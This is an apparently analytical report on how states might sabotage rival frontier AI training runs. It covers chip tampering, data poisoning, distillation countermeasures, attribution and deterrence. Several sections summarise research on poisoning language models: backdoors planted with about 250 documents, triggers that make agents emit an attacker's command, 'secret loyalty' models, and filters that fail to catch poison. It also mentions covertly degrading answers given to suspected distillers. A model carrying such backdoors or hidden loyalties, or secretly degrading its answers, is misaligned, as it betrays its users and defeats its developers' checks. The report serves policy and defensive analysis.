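Suspicion of tampering also hurts the supplier. Cisco's orders from China fell by 18% in a single quarter in 2013, months before the photographs of the opened carton appeared, and its executives partly blamed Snowden's disclosures about NSA spying. Supermicro's shares lost about 40% of their value on the day of Bloomberg's report. *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025) reported that experts in China warned that proven security risks would deal a "huge blow" to Nvidia's global business. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal, but it is impossible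 to say how much of this is due to suspicion, because export controls and Beijing's support for domestic chips also play a part.

If the United States spread doubts about Nvidia's chips, it would damage one of its own most valuable companies and encourage Chinese developers to switch to Huawei. American agencies would also lose whatever access Nvidia's chips might have given them. China has less to lose by casting doubt on the hardware in American clusters, because it supplies little of the most important hardware. But the doubts would need to be credible, and American developers have few alternatives to their current suppliers.

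### Deniable, but slow and hard to aim

Small-scale tampering is quite deniable because accelerators often fail anyway, and so many companies handle them that even proof of tampering might not show who did it. But unlike malware, which can erase itself, an altered chip stays with the victim, and a laboratory could examine it years later.

Detection depends on the method. A buyer has a fair chance of finding altered boards if there are many of them, but almost no chance of finding a change the manufacturer made to the silicon. The cluster's operator would notice a remote shutdown at once. Premature chip failures would look accidental until there were unusually many of them, which is also when they would begin to delay the run.

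A kill switch in every accelerator could be highly effective against a developer that had no other hardware. The other forms of tampering would probably delay a frontier run by only a few days, unless the saboteur altered a large share of the cluster or the developer didn't check its results. A saboteur can target a particular developer by intercepting its shipments, but this reaches too few machines. Altering the chip design would reach enough of them, but the work has to begin two or three years before the run, when nobody knows which developer will be ahead or which chips it will use.

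Factory tampering is also hard to confine to a rival's cluster. Nvidia lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems among the uses of its GPUs, and a fault in a shared design or component could affect many of these. Chinese AI companies rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, so if China corrupted a part used in Nvidia's servers, some of the failures might interrupt its own companies' training runs.

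## Could corrupted training data hold a frontier model back?

A frontier model learns from more text than anyone could read, much of it from websites where anyone can post. A state could plant material there to change what a rival's model learns, which security researchers call data poisoning. It could do this without entering the rival's cluster, cutting its power or tampering with its chips. Experiments show that a small amount of poisoned data can implant a hidden behaviour, but they give little reason to think that poisoning can make a frontier model much less capable, which is what a state that wants delay would need.

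### Making a model worse and making it disloyal

Banerjee and Aarne consider model sabotage, which only makes a model worse, "relatively straightforward to detect", because developers regularly test what their models can do. That seems right for any loss large enough to matter, since a model that is months behind its intended level must do worse at ordinary tasks such as programming and mathematics. But developers could not tell from these tests that bad data was the cause.

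Model subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker, takes several forms. The crudest is a constant political slant, which testers can find by asking many questions about politics. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase, and testers don't know which phrase to try. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a "secret loyalty", where the model looks for ways to help the attacker without a trigger. They judged that the models of the time were not capable of this but later ones might soon be.

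### What 250 documents can do

The best-known experiment on poisoning, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), tested backdoors. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, and the others on half or twice as many. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. These were meant to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever it saw a certain trigger and behave normally otherwise.

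The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger datasets safer. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger dataset offers no such protection and gives the attacker more places to plant them.

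The poisoned models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent, so the result is not evidence that anyone with a few hundred web pages can ruin a frontier model. A developer whose model produces gibberish after a phrase that nobody types has lost almost nothing, and its next model will not be delayed.

Planting a backdoor is probably easier than damaging a general skill because the trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts the few documents that show the model how to respond to it. A general skill such as arithmetic is learned from a vast number of examples, and 250 bad ones would hardly change what the model learns from the rest. The finding is also untested at the frontier. Meta has trained a model with two trillion weights, about 150 times as many as the largest in this experiment. The number of documents needed stayed so steady across the sizes tested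 that it may well hold for larger models, but that still wouldn't show that so few documents could damage a model's general skills.

### How much bad data would cause a delay?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much planted material it would take to lower a frontier model's overall ability. The nearest evidence comes from studies that implanted a specific behaviour and then checked whether the poison had also damaged normal performance. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained from scratch, while *PoisonForge* (2026) tested existing models that had been trained further on poisoned examples.

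| Experiment | Amount of poison | Intended effect | Change in ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger | Normal text without the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.1% of pre-training data | A harmful command after a trigger | Average score of 58.5%, against 58.3% for a clean model |
| *PoisonForge* | 1% of further training data | Misbehaviour on chosen tasks | 1.0 percentage point on average, up or down |

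In *PoisonForge*, the largest of 36 score differences between the poisoned and original models was 3.4 points, and the poisoned model scored slightly higher in 16 cases, so most of the variation is probably chance. The researchers wanted to leave general ability intact, and a saboteur who wanted to damage it would choose different material, so these results do not show the most damage a saboteur could do.

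As a rough calculation, suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens for 100 days and a saboteur makes 1% of the text worthless. The developer would need one more day to train on as much good text as planned. To cause that delay, the saboteur would have to spoil 150 billion tokens, or about 89 million documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. A two-month delay would require making more than a third of the training text worthless, which no developer would overlook.

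False material could do more harm than worthless material, because the model may learn the falsehoods. A saboteur could also target a subject with few good sources, where a modest amount of bad text would make up a large share of the training data on it. The model might then be poor at that subject, but the developer could correct this with a little further training.

### Does later training remove the damage?

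Whether post-training removes the effects of poison in the pre-training data depends on the kind of effect, judging by two experiments from 2026.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tried to give models a lasting preference for one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data in which up to 0.1% of the tokens favoured one brand. At 0.1%, the largest model chose the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. The difference fell to 2.6 points after further training on clean examples of helpful conversation. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after this training, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

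Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite for backdoors. They pre-trained models with up to four billion weights, again poisoning 0.1% of the data, then used three stages of clean training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With the other kind, the largest agent did so for only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command.

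The experiments used different models and training methods, so the contrast may have several causes. One likely cause is that clean training gives a model plenty of practice at ordinary tasks, which can correct faults that affect those tasks. Clean training contains no examples of the trigger, so it does little to correct the model's response to the trigger, although Souly and colleagues found that more clean pre-training slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that varied between experiments. A general loss of ability would affect ordinary tasks, so later training should repair at least part of it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but if this is right, a developer's normal methods are best at repairing the kind of damage that would delay it.

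### How bad data could get in

The public web is the easiest route, and some opponents of AI are already trying it. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and computer code with deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to the programs that collect training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 14 documents containing its output from the first half of 2026 in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. AI companies also collect pages themselves and do not publish what they store, so the true number may be much larger, but it would have to be millions of times larger to reach the 89 million in the example above.

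Zhang and colleagues also checked a sample of 322 documents by hand and found errors in only 68%, so almost a third of the supposedly poisoned documents were harmless. They did not measure whether the documents with errors had harmed any model.

A state could instead add material to other people's websites. Graf and colleagues simulated this with public comments on copies of archived pages, without posting anything on live sites. They estimated the chance that a comment on a random page would end up in training data by multiplying three probabilities:

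0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Only 3.4% of pages had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, so planted comments survived on about one page in 750. A patient attacker with automated tools could still get a few hundred documents into a dataset, which may be enough for a backdoor. The method is impractical for spoiling a dataset in bulk, because most pages had no comments and the planted ones averaged fewer than 40 words. The estimate also depends on one published set of filters, and the leading developers mostly keep theirs secret. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning through the web as "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control which material the developer will use.

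Attackers can also corrupt training data through public code repositories. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that this later let users get around the model's safety rules. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. If this is accurate, one person working alone subverted a leading model but did not make it less capable.

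Developers also buy data, mainly for post-training, and hire contractors to write examples or judge answers. Souly and colleagues point out that a hostile intelligence service could infiltrate these contractors. When they implanted a backdoor during post-training, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check post-training data less strictly than web text because they expect attacks from the public internet, not from their own suppliers or staff. But a purchased dataset is far smaller than the web, has a known seller, and is easier to replace.

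Training tasks for agents are a newer kind of purchased data. In one such task, the model might have to repair a program on a simulated computer, and software then scores the attempt. If the scoring were wrong, the model would learn whatever wrong behavior scored well. Scoring errors also happen by accident, so developers already have reason to look for faulty tasks. Deliberate tampering could waste part of an expensive stage of training, but there is little public evidence on how much harm it would do or how easily developers would notice it.

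### Filters, records and trial runs

Developers filter web text heavily before training, mostly to remove spam, repetition and badly formed pages, but these filters were not made to detect lies. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through a public filtering system, and 93.6% of it passed, against 95.0% of ordinary code. They also asked six language models to find the errors that human reviewers had found, but the models' results matched the reviewers' only weakly to moderately. More capable models may do better, but checking trillions of tokens this way would be expensive.

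Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. Subtle poison in post-training data can be even harder to filter. Banerjee and Aarne describe the Phantom Transfer experiment, in which a model used as a filter was given an exact description of the attack and still failed to remove the poisoned examples.

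Developers can use records of provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and when, without judging whether a text is true. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers give less weight to pages that accept anonymous contributions, treat comments separately from the main article, and compare a page with an earlier copy to see what has changed. If a source later turns out to be bad, developers can also use the records to find other material that came from it.

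The best defence against a general loss of ability is a trial run, in which the developer trains a small model on a sample of the data before the full run. If 1% of the dataset is bad, about 1% of a random sample will be bad too, and comparing the small model with one trained on trusted data may reveal the effect. But a 1% sample of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents would contain only two or three of them, far too few to implant a backdoor in the small model. A successful trial is therefore some evidence that the data will not hold the model back, but almost no evidence that the data is free of backdoors.

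If bad data gets through and is scattered across the whole dataset, it affects every checkpoint, so engineers cannot return to one from before the attack, as they might after an intrusion in the cluster. If they noticed on day 20 of a 100-day run and spent five days cleaning the data, they would start again 25 days late. If they noticed only at the end, repeating the run would take more than three months. They would be very unlikely to need that, because damage serious enough to justify a new run would normally have appeared in tests much earlier. If the damage were smaller, they could keep the model and continue training it on better data.

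### Bad answers for suspected copyists

A developer can also supply bad data to a rival through its own product. If it suspects that the rival is distilling its model, it could deliberately give that rival worse answers. In this case the leader sabotages the follower without having to break into anything.

The US government now recommends this openly. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies advised American developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the copied data would be worth less. According to Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade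 answers*, developers would do this without telling the user, and only for requests they were highly confident were malicious.

American companies had made similar accusations before. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Neither Anthropic nor the US government is neutral. The US agencies also say DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The error may be only in the dates, and it does not refute the wider charge.

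China rejected the charge the day after the agencies made it. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (Chan (2026), *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless but also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too (Xinhua (2026), *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The six companies do not appear to have replied in public. The ministry's defence of distillation does not settle the main dispute, because the agencies also accept that the technique can be legitimate. They object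 to the scale, the disguised access and the breach of the American companies' terms.

There is much less evidence that any American developer has degraded its answers. In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. The blogger alex000kim (2026) found a setting that would add descriptions of fake tools to Claude Code's traffic, so anyone recording that traffic to train a competing model would also collect the decoys. The security company Trend Micro describes the same mechanism. The code shows that Anthropic built the feature, but not how widely it was used or whether it harmed a competitor's model.

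Anthropic has since reported success with withholding data from distillers rather than corrupting it. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90–99%. These safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the working that the model writes before its answer, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

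A developer may do better to withhold answers than to alter them. Anthropic says that the resellers who supply distillers mix their requests with those of unrelated customers, so altered answers could reach customers who have copied nothing. The US agencies say that the Chinese companies already test for such countermeasures. A distiller that detects altered answers can discard them, and it can check many answers in programming or mathematics without relying on the model that wrote them.

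If Chinese developers depend on distillation as much as the agencies and Mahmood believe, either method could slow them far more than poisoned data on the public web could slow an American developer. If a follower had been advancing as fast as the leader and losing good outputs slowed it by 20%, it would be 2.4 months further behind after a year. The 20% is illustrative, since nobody outside these companies knows the real figure. Neither method would help a state whose rival does not copy its models.

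### Distrust of a poisoned model

Poison on the public web is highly deniable because the web is already full of accidental errors, and campaigns such as Poison Fountain provide other suspects. Purchased data is riskier for the saboteur because the developer knows who sold it. A general loss of ability would be fairly easy to notice, though perhaps hard to recognise as sabotage. A well-made backdoor could remain hidden for the life of the model. Poisoning looks like a poor way to delay a frontier model, because small amounts have little effect and it is difficult to place more without the developer noticing.

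Corrupted data is also hard to aim at only one country's developers. Chinese and American developers can both train on the public web, so a state that filled it with bad text would harm its own developers too. If those developers also distilled the rival's model, they might copy some of its faults.

Discovering a backdoor could do more harm than the poisoned data itself. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a case in 2028 in which a developer finds that its programming model has been adding security holes to American software for nine months. Companies and agencies can no longer tell which of their code is safe, so they rewrite years of work, and Chinese competitors gain customers. Most of the harm in this case falls on the model's users, but the developer might also have to withdraw the model and repeat a 100-day run on data it trusted. That delay would be far longer than the one day lost if 1% of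 the training text were worthless.

An unfounded rumour might have a similar effect, since no test can prove that a model has no backdoor. It would probably do most damage among governments and banks, which can refuse a model they do not trust. The developer could still use a suspect model for its own research, under close monitoring, and in a tight race it probably would. Distrust might therefore drive away customers without delaying the developer's next model much.

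## Would the victim notice, and could it name the culprit?

To respond to sabotage, a government has to establish that something is wrong, that somebody caused it deliberately, and that a particular state was responsible. These findings can come months apart, as they did at the smaller of the two Polish heating plants, where investigators still have not named the hackers.

A developer can often rescue its training run once it knows something is wrong. To keep the saboteur from coming back, it also needs to know the cause was deliberate. Its government needs to identify the culprit before it can protest, impose sanctions or retaliate.

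### How likely is it that a bad week was sabotage?

Suppose a developer's training run keeps failing for a week for no clear reason, and that sabotage causes one such week in 1,000. The engineers then notice that the faults affect the company's most important run but no other work on the cluster. If this pattern appears in 40% of sabotaged weeks and 2% of ordinary bad weeks, it is 20 times as likely under sabotage.

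Most bad weeks that show this pattern are not sabotage, even though the pattern is much more common in sabotaged weeks, because ordinary bad weeks far outnumber them. Of 50,000 bad weeks, 50 are sabotage. The pattern appears in 20 of those and in 999 of the other 49,950, so engineers who see it are looking at sabotage in 20 cases out of 1,019, or about 2%.

The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds. The odds of sabotage start at 1 to 999, and the evidence multiplies them by 20. If a saboteur who caused one such week would also cause the next, a second week with the same pattern multiplies them by 20 again:

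| Bad weeks with the pattern | Chance of sabotage if accidents are independent | Chance if accidents may share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% |
| 3 | 89% | 7% |
| 4 | 99% | 14% |

The last column is often more realistic. A software bug or a bad batch of chips that hits the largest run once will probably hit it again. Meta's engineers, for example, traced 37 interruptions to seven servers. The column therefore assumes that each week of faults after the first is only twice as likely under sabotage as without it. Faults that continue after a developer has replaced both the machines and the software are better evidence of sabotage than a longer list of similar faults.

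The starting figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. If an intelligence agency warned that a rival was planning an attack, and the developer raised the figure to one in 50, one suspicious week would mean a 29% chance of sabotage. If the developer raised it to one in ten, the chance would be 69%. During a crisis, a developer could therefore blame sabotage for a fault it would otherwise put down to bad luck.

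Even a 2% chance of sabotage can justify an investigation. If hidden sabotage would waste half of a $400 million run, a 2% chance of it means an expected loss of $4 million, so a $1 million inquiry that reliably found the cause would be worth the money. A government needs to be much more certain before it accuses anyone. Suppose investigators are 89% sure that a run was sabotaged, and think there is a 70% chance that any saboteur worked for the rival state rather than being an insider, a criminal, an activist or another state. The chance that the rival did it is then only 62%.

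### Can investigators still name a state?

To identify hackers, investigators compare an intrusion with earlier ones, looking at the tools, methods and servers used, the operators' language and the choice of targets. Governments can add intercepted messages and informants' reports, which they seldom publish.

Attribution can change as evidence comes in. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) traces how Microsoft and two security companies revised their views of an attack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. When Adamov and Carlsson analysed the technical evidence with statistical methods and ChatGPT, some of it matched one unit of Russian military intelligence, but the stronger evidence pointed to another. ChatGPT did better when they gave it additional intelligence. They already knew the accepted answer, so their task was easier than attributing a new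 attack. But both units belong to the same agency, so confusing them would not have cleared Russia.

AI appears to be making hackers' methods less useful for identifying them. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, told AI agents to imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, using public descriptions of how each group works. They ran 20 attacks on simulated networks defended by other AI agents. In the ten attacks on a company network, 55–80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the published profile of the group they were imitating. All five imitations began in much the same way, so a defender who saw only the early steps could not have told them apart.

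Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now pass for state hackers, which goes somewhat further than their experiment supports. Real groups share many techniques, so a partial match with one group's profile might not convince an analyst. The agents also didn't write custom malware or conceal their traces as the real groups do. The company that led the study develops AI security tools, so it has an interest in the result.

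Anthropic's investigators, reporting on real attacks in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also write that sophistication is no longer "a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". One case involved two undergraduates at a Chinese university whose automated system found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month, according to Otto (2026) in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports a similar warning from Google.

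Anthropic still linked one of the campaigns to Russia. An operator spoke Russian, the methods resembled those of a known Russian group, and the targets included Ukrainian officials and makers of drone parts. Anthropic also had an unusual view of the operation because the hackers were using its model, Claude.

Investigators lose a source of evidence when hackers use a model whose developer does not report misuse. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) says that Chinese developers do not report it. The paper describes an attack in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents compromised at least 85 Taiwanese government accounts over four days. The Israeli company that analysed the attack could not tell which model had powered it, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion without naming a culprit.

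Patient investigation can still identify an attacker. Lee also reports that in August the US Justice Department seized internet domains from a hacking group that had operated since 2018, and traced the group to a contractor in Nanjing whose clients included China's security ministry and army. Human engineers had built the group's tools years before AI agents were available, so the case is weak evidence about future operations. SecurityBrief reports a security company's view that shared tools make attribution harder but that states' broader aims remain visible.

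Few states have an obvious motive to sabotage a frontier training run. That makes it easy to guess the culprit, but motive alone isn't good evidence. A rival would welcome an accident just as much as a successful attack, and a third country might want the United States and China to blame each other.

### Why secret sabotage makes a poor warning

A saboteur may want the victim to know who was responsible. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, distinguish between hiding an operation while it is under way and hiding who ordered it. Hackers nearly always need to hide the operation, because a victim who knew about it could block it. Whether they also hide their government's role depends on what the government wants. A government that only wants to disrupt something gains nothing by claiming credit, and may lose its access to the victim's systems if it does.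 A government that wants to coerce the victim usually has to claim credit, so that the victim believes that government could strike again.

Covert sabotage is a poor fit for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which depends on coercion. The more the damage looks like bad luck, the less it discourages the victim from trying again.

Poznansky and Perkoski suggest that a saboteur could admit responsibility in private. The victim's government could then give way without facing public pressure to retaliate. But it would also know to look for intruders, and it might not believe the claim, since anyone can take credit for an accident. *Attacking Big Data*, a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, for example, repeats a well-known story that sabotaged American software caused a pipeline disaster in the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. The story rests largely on the 2004 memoir of Thomas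 Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, and a former KGB officer has blamed poor construction instead. To be believed, a saboteur would have to reveal details that only it could know, and these would help the victim's engineers shut it out.

Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, describe another way to send a message, implausible deniability, in which a government refuses to acknowledge an operation although almost everyone knows it was responsible. They argue that many famous covert operations worked like this, and that truly deniable ones were always rarer than official doctrine implied. British officials in the 1960s distinguished the two kinds, calling an operation "untraceable" if it left no proof of Britain's role and "deniable" if it left evidence but ministers could still deny that role in public.

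Covert action can send a message only if the target notices it and understands it. Cormac and Aldrich's closest example to MAIM is Israel's 2007 air strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor. Israel did not acknowledge the strike but wanted Iran to draw the obvious conclusion, so the warning depended on nobody believing Israel's denials. A bombed building is plainly the result of an attack, but a victim whose AI model turns out to be disappointing may not realise that anyone attacked it. Even when the target knows it has been attacked, the message can get lost. Cormac and Aldrich note that British raids in Indonesia in the 1960s failed as signals partly because the Indonesian army communicated so badly.

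Even a victim that knows what happened may keep quiet. The political scientist Austin Carson studied governments that did so in his book *Secret Wars*, which several scholars debate in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fight in the air war against the United States and its allies. American intelligence soon detected them, but according to Lawfare, the US government kept the secret until it declassified documents half a century later. Carson argues that both governments feared a wider war if their publics found out and demanded retaliation. His explanation fits 12 of the 16 interventions he examined.

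A government that discovered a rival's sabotage might also keep quiet about it. It could improve its defences, perhaps retaliate in secret, and avoid a public crisis. Carson thinks a rival that sees this hidden response can infer that the government wants to keep the conflict limited.

John Schuessler, one of the reviewers, gives a reason to doubt that this would work for AI. He thinks states fought these wars in secret because they could tolerate losing them, and he would not expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. A government that believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power would presumably care about it at least as much as about Taiwan.

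The victim's government might also be unable to keep the secret. Carson expects rivals to keep a secret together only when nobody else is likely to reveal it. In the Korean War, governments held most of the evidence. If a training run were sabotaged, a private developer, its employees and its security contractors would have the evidence first. Stuxnet and fast16 both became public through security companies, regardless of what the governments involved may have wanted.

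### Can rivals see what they are supposed to deter?

The saboteur has a problem of its own, because it must judge whether the rival's project is dangerous enough to attack. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM asks states to see more than they can. He gives four reasons:

- States would watch chips, computing power and data centres, which are poor guides to progress if the breakthrough is a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 although it had needed much less infrastructure than leading American models.
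- Progress may come in sudden bursts, leaving too little time to detect it and respond.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, develop frontier AI, so intelligence agencies must watch them all.
- Watching requires spying, and a spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its secrets. The victim has reason to treat both as hostile.

Because of these weaknesses, a state might miss a real breakthrough and act too late. Or it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing project, mistake this for a rush to superintelligence, and order needless sabotage. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side considers striking first because it expects the other to do so.

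Hendrycks and Khoja published a reply to MAIM's critics a month later. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone endorses the idea, and they propose stabilising measures to turn this temptation into deterrence. Arnold acknowledges that Hendrycks and colleagues had already asked for ways to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones, including better communication and, eventually, AI-assisted verification.

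The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but a weaker one to Arnold, because a temptation to attack does not help a state see what it is attacking. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from a research institute that favours halting the most advanced AI development, discusses an earlier proposal for an international ban that also requires governments to be able to detect a particular level of progress and stop it in time. Wildeford contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack and nobody could doubt that someone had crossed it.

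Satellite images and permits already show outsiders a good deal of the hardware, but not whether it is training a new model or serving customers. A state would probably need access to the developer's internal systems to find that out, and a developer that found the intruders could not easily tell whether they meant to spy or to interfere.

### Blaming a rival for an accident

That ambiguity could turn an ordinary breakdown into an international incident. Suppose foreign spies are in the networks of 30% of developers, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and that investigators find them in 90% of sabotage cases. Finding spies after a failed run would then make sabotage only about three times as likely, raising a chance of one in 1,000 to about three in 1,000. But a government that had just found a foreign intelligence service inside its leading developer might well conclude that the run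 had been sabotaged.

Officials have wrongly blamed hackers for an equipment failure before. In November 2011, a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that hackers using a Russian internet address had broken into a water utility and burned out a pump. Federal investigators found no evidence of an attack. The login came from a contractor who had checked the system at the utility's request while on holiday in Russia, months before the pump failed.

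Such a mistake can do far more harm when two countries are already close to war. In February 1898 an explosion sank the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour and killed more than 260 people. A naval court of inquiry concluded that a mine had caused it but could not establish who was responsible. Many Americans blamed Spain anyway, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover found that a fire inside the ship was the more likely cause. The war had deeper roots in Spain's rule over Cuba, but the explosion made restraint much harder to defend.

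A dispute over AI might escalate more quietly. The United States might lose a training run to a fault, blame China and secretly sabotage a Chinese run in return. China, having done nothing, would see the attack as unprovoked and might respond in kind. The roles could also be reversed. Neither government could explain its actions in public without admitting to sabotage. An innocent government's denial might persuade nobody, because it would sound the same as a guilty one's and would follow the many implausible denials that Cormac and Aldrich describe.

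Governments would at least have time to investigate. Unlike a state warned of incoming missiles, a state investigating a failed training run can wait a month for better evidence and still respond. Waiting would feel more dangerous if the government thought its rival was weeks away from superintelligence, which is the situation Arnold worries about most.

Nuclear retaliation is the extreme case. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US Defense Department wrote that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". It listed attacks on civilians, infrastructure and nuclear command systems as examples. The passage did not mention cyberattacks, but many analysts thought it covered the most devastating ones. David Sanger and William Broad of The New York Times had reported this interpretation from a leaked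 draft in January 2018. Pentagon officials denied that the review lowered the threshold for nuclear use. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration wrote of deterring a "narrow range" of other strategic attacks, which still left the boundary vague.

Secretly corrupting a training run would fall far below that threshold on any reasonable reading. An attack on a data centre's power supply that blacked out a region, or an intrusion that spread to military networks, would come closer. The saboteur might not have intended either result, but the victim would have to judge whether it had during the emergency.

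### Is sabotage without force legal?

A state might not violate international law by spoiling a rival's training data, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argue in their Lieber Institute analysis. They consider US operations against Chinese data, but their reasoning would apply equally to Chinese operations against American developers.

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation or with the other state's consent. Data poisoning probably does not count as force, but physical destruction is a harder case. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force because it broke machines, although no state has formally taken that position. An operation that destroyed a data centre's transformers would raise the same question.

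Even when sabotage falls below the level of force, the rule of non-intervention forbids one state to coerce another in matters the other has a right to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say the intended outcome matters more than the act of corrupting data. An operation may be coercive if it aims to dictate the rival's policy, but perhaps not if it merely makes a model worse. Sabotage meant to force a government to abandon an AI project, as in MAIM, would therefore be harder to justify than sabotage meant only to delay it.

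Corn and Jensen do not treat sovereignty as a separate rule, and governments disagree about whether it is one. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he could find no specific sovereignty rule for cyber operations. France declared in 2019 that a state's cyberattack on French digital systems violates French sovereignty. China also insists that sovereignty applies in cyberspace. Under the French view, almost any intrusion that damaged a training run would be unlawful, while under the British view it would be unlawful only if it broke another rule, such as the ban on force or coercion.

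International law lets the victim of an unlawful act take countermeasures, which are normally illegal steps meant to make the offender stop. They must be proportionate and not involve force. Corn and Jensen conclude that developing AI is not usually unlawful in itself, so a state could not ordinarily call sabotage a countermeasure just because its rival was ahead.

If the rival had committed sabotage first, the victim might be able to take countermeasures, but it would have to identify the right state. A government that disrupted another country's computers in response to an accident or somebody else's attack could not excuse itself by pleading good faith. It would itself have acted unlawfully, and the country it had wrongly accused might then be entitled to take countermeasures against it.

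## How much delay could sabotage buy?

A government willing to risk exposure still has to estimate how much time sabotage would gain it. The delay to a training run is only a starting point, because the victim can make up part of the lost time elsewhere.

### From a late run to a late capability

If an intruder ruins 30 days of work in a 100-day run and the engineers redo that work from an undamaged checkpoint, the run finishes a month late. The developer's overall progress in AI slips by less than a month, because its researchers keep working in the meantime. They can test new designs on other machines and use the models they already have to help.

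Some of what they learn reduces the computing that the next model needs. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developers need about six times less computing each year to reach the same level of capability. If methods keep improving at that rate while a run of *L* days waits *D* days to start, the developer reaches the intended level late by

*D* − *L*(1 − 6^(−*D*/365))

days. A 100-day run that starts six weeks late needs only 81 days, so the developer gets there about 23 days late instead of 42. This saving is available mainly before a run begins. Once it is under way, engineers are largely committed to the methods they started with, so a saboteur who strikes in the middle keeps more of the delay.

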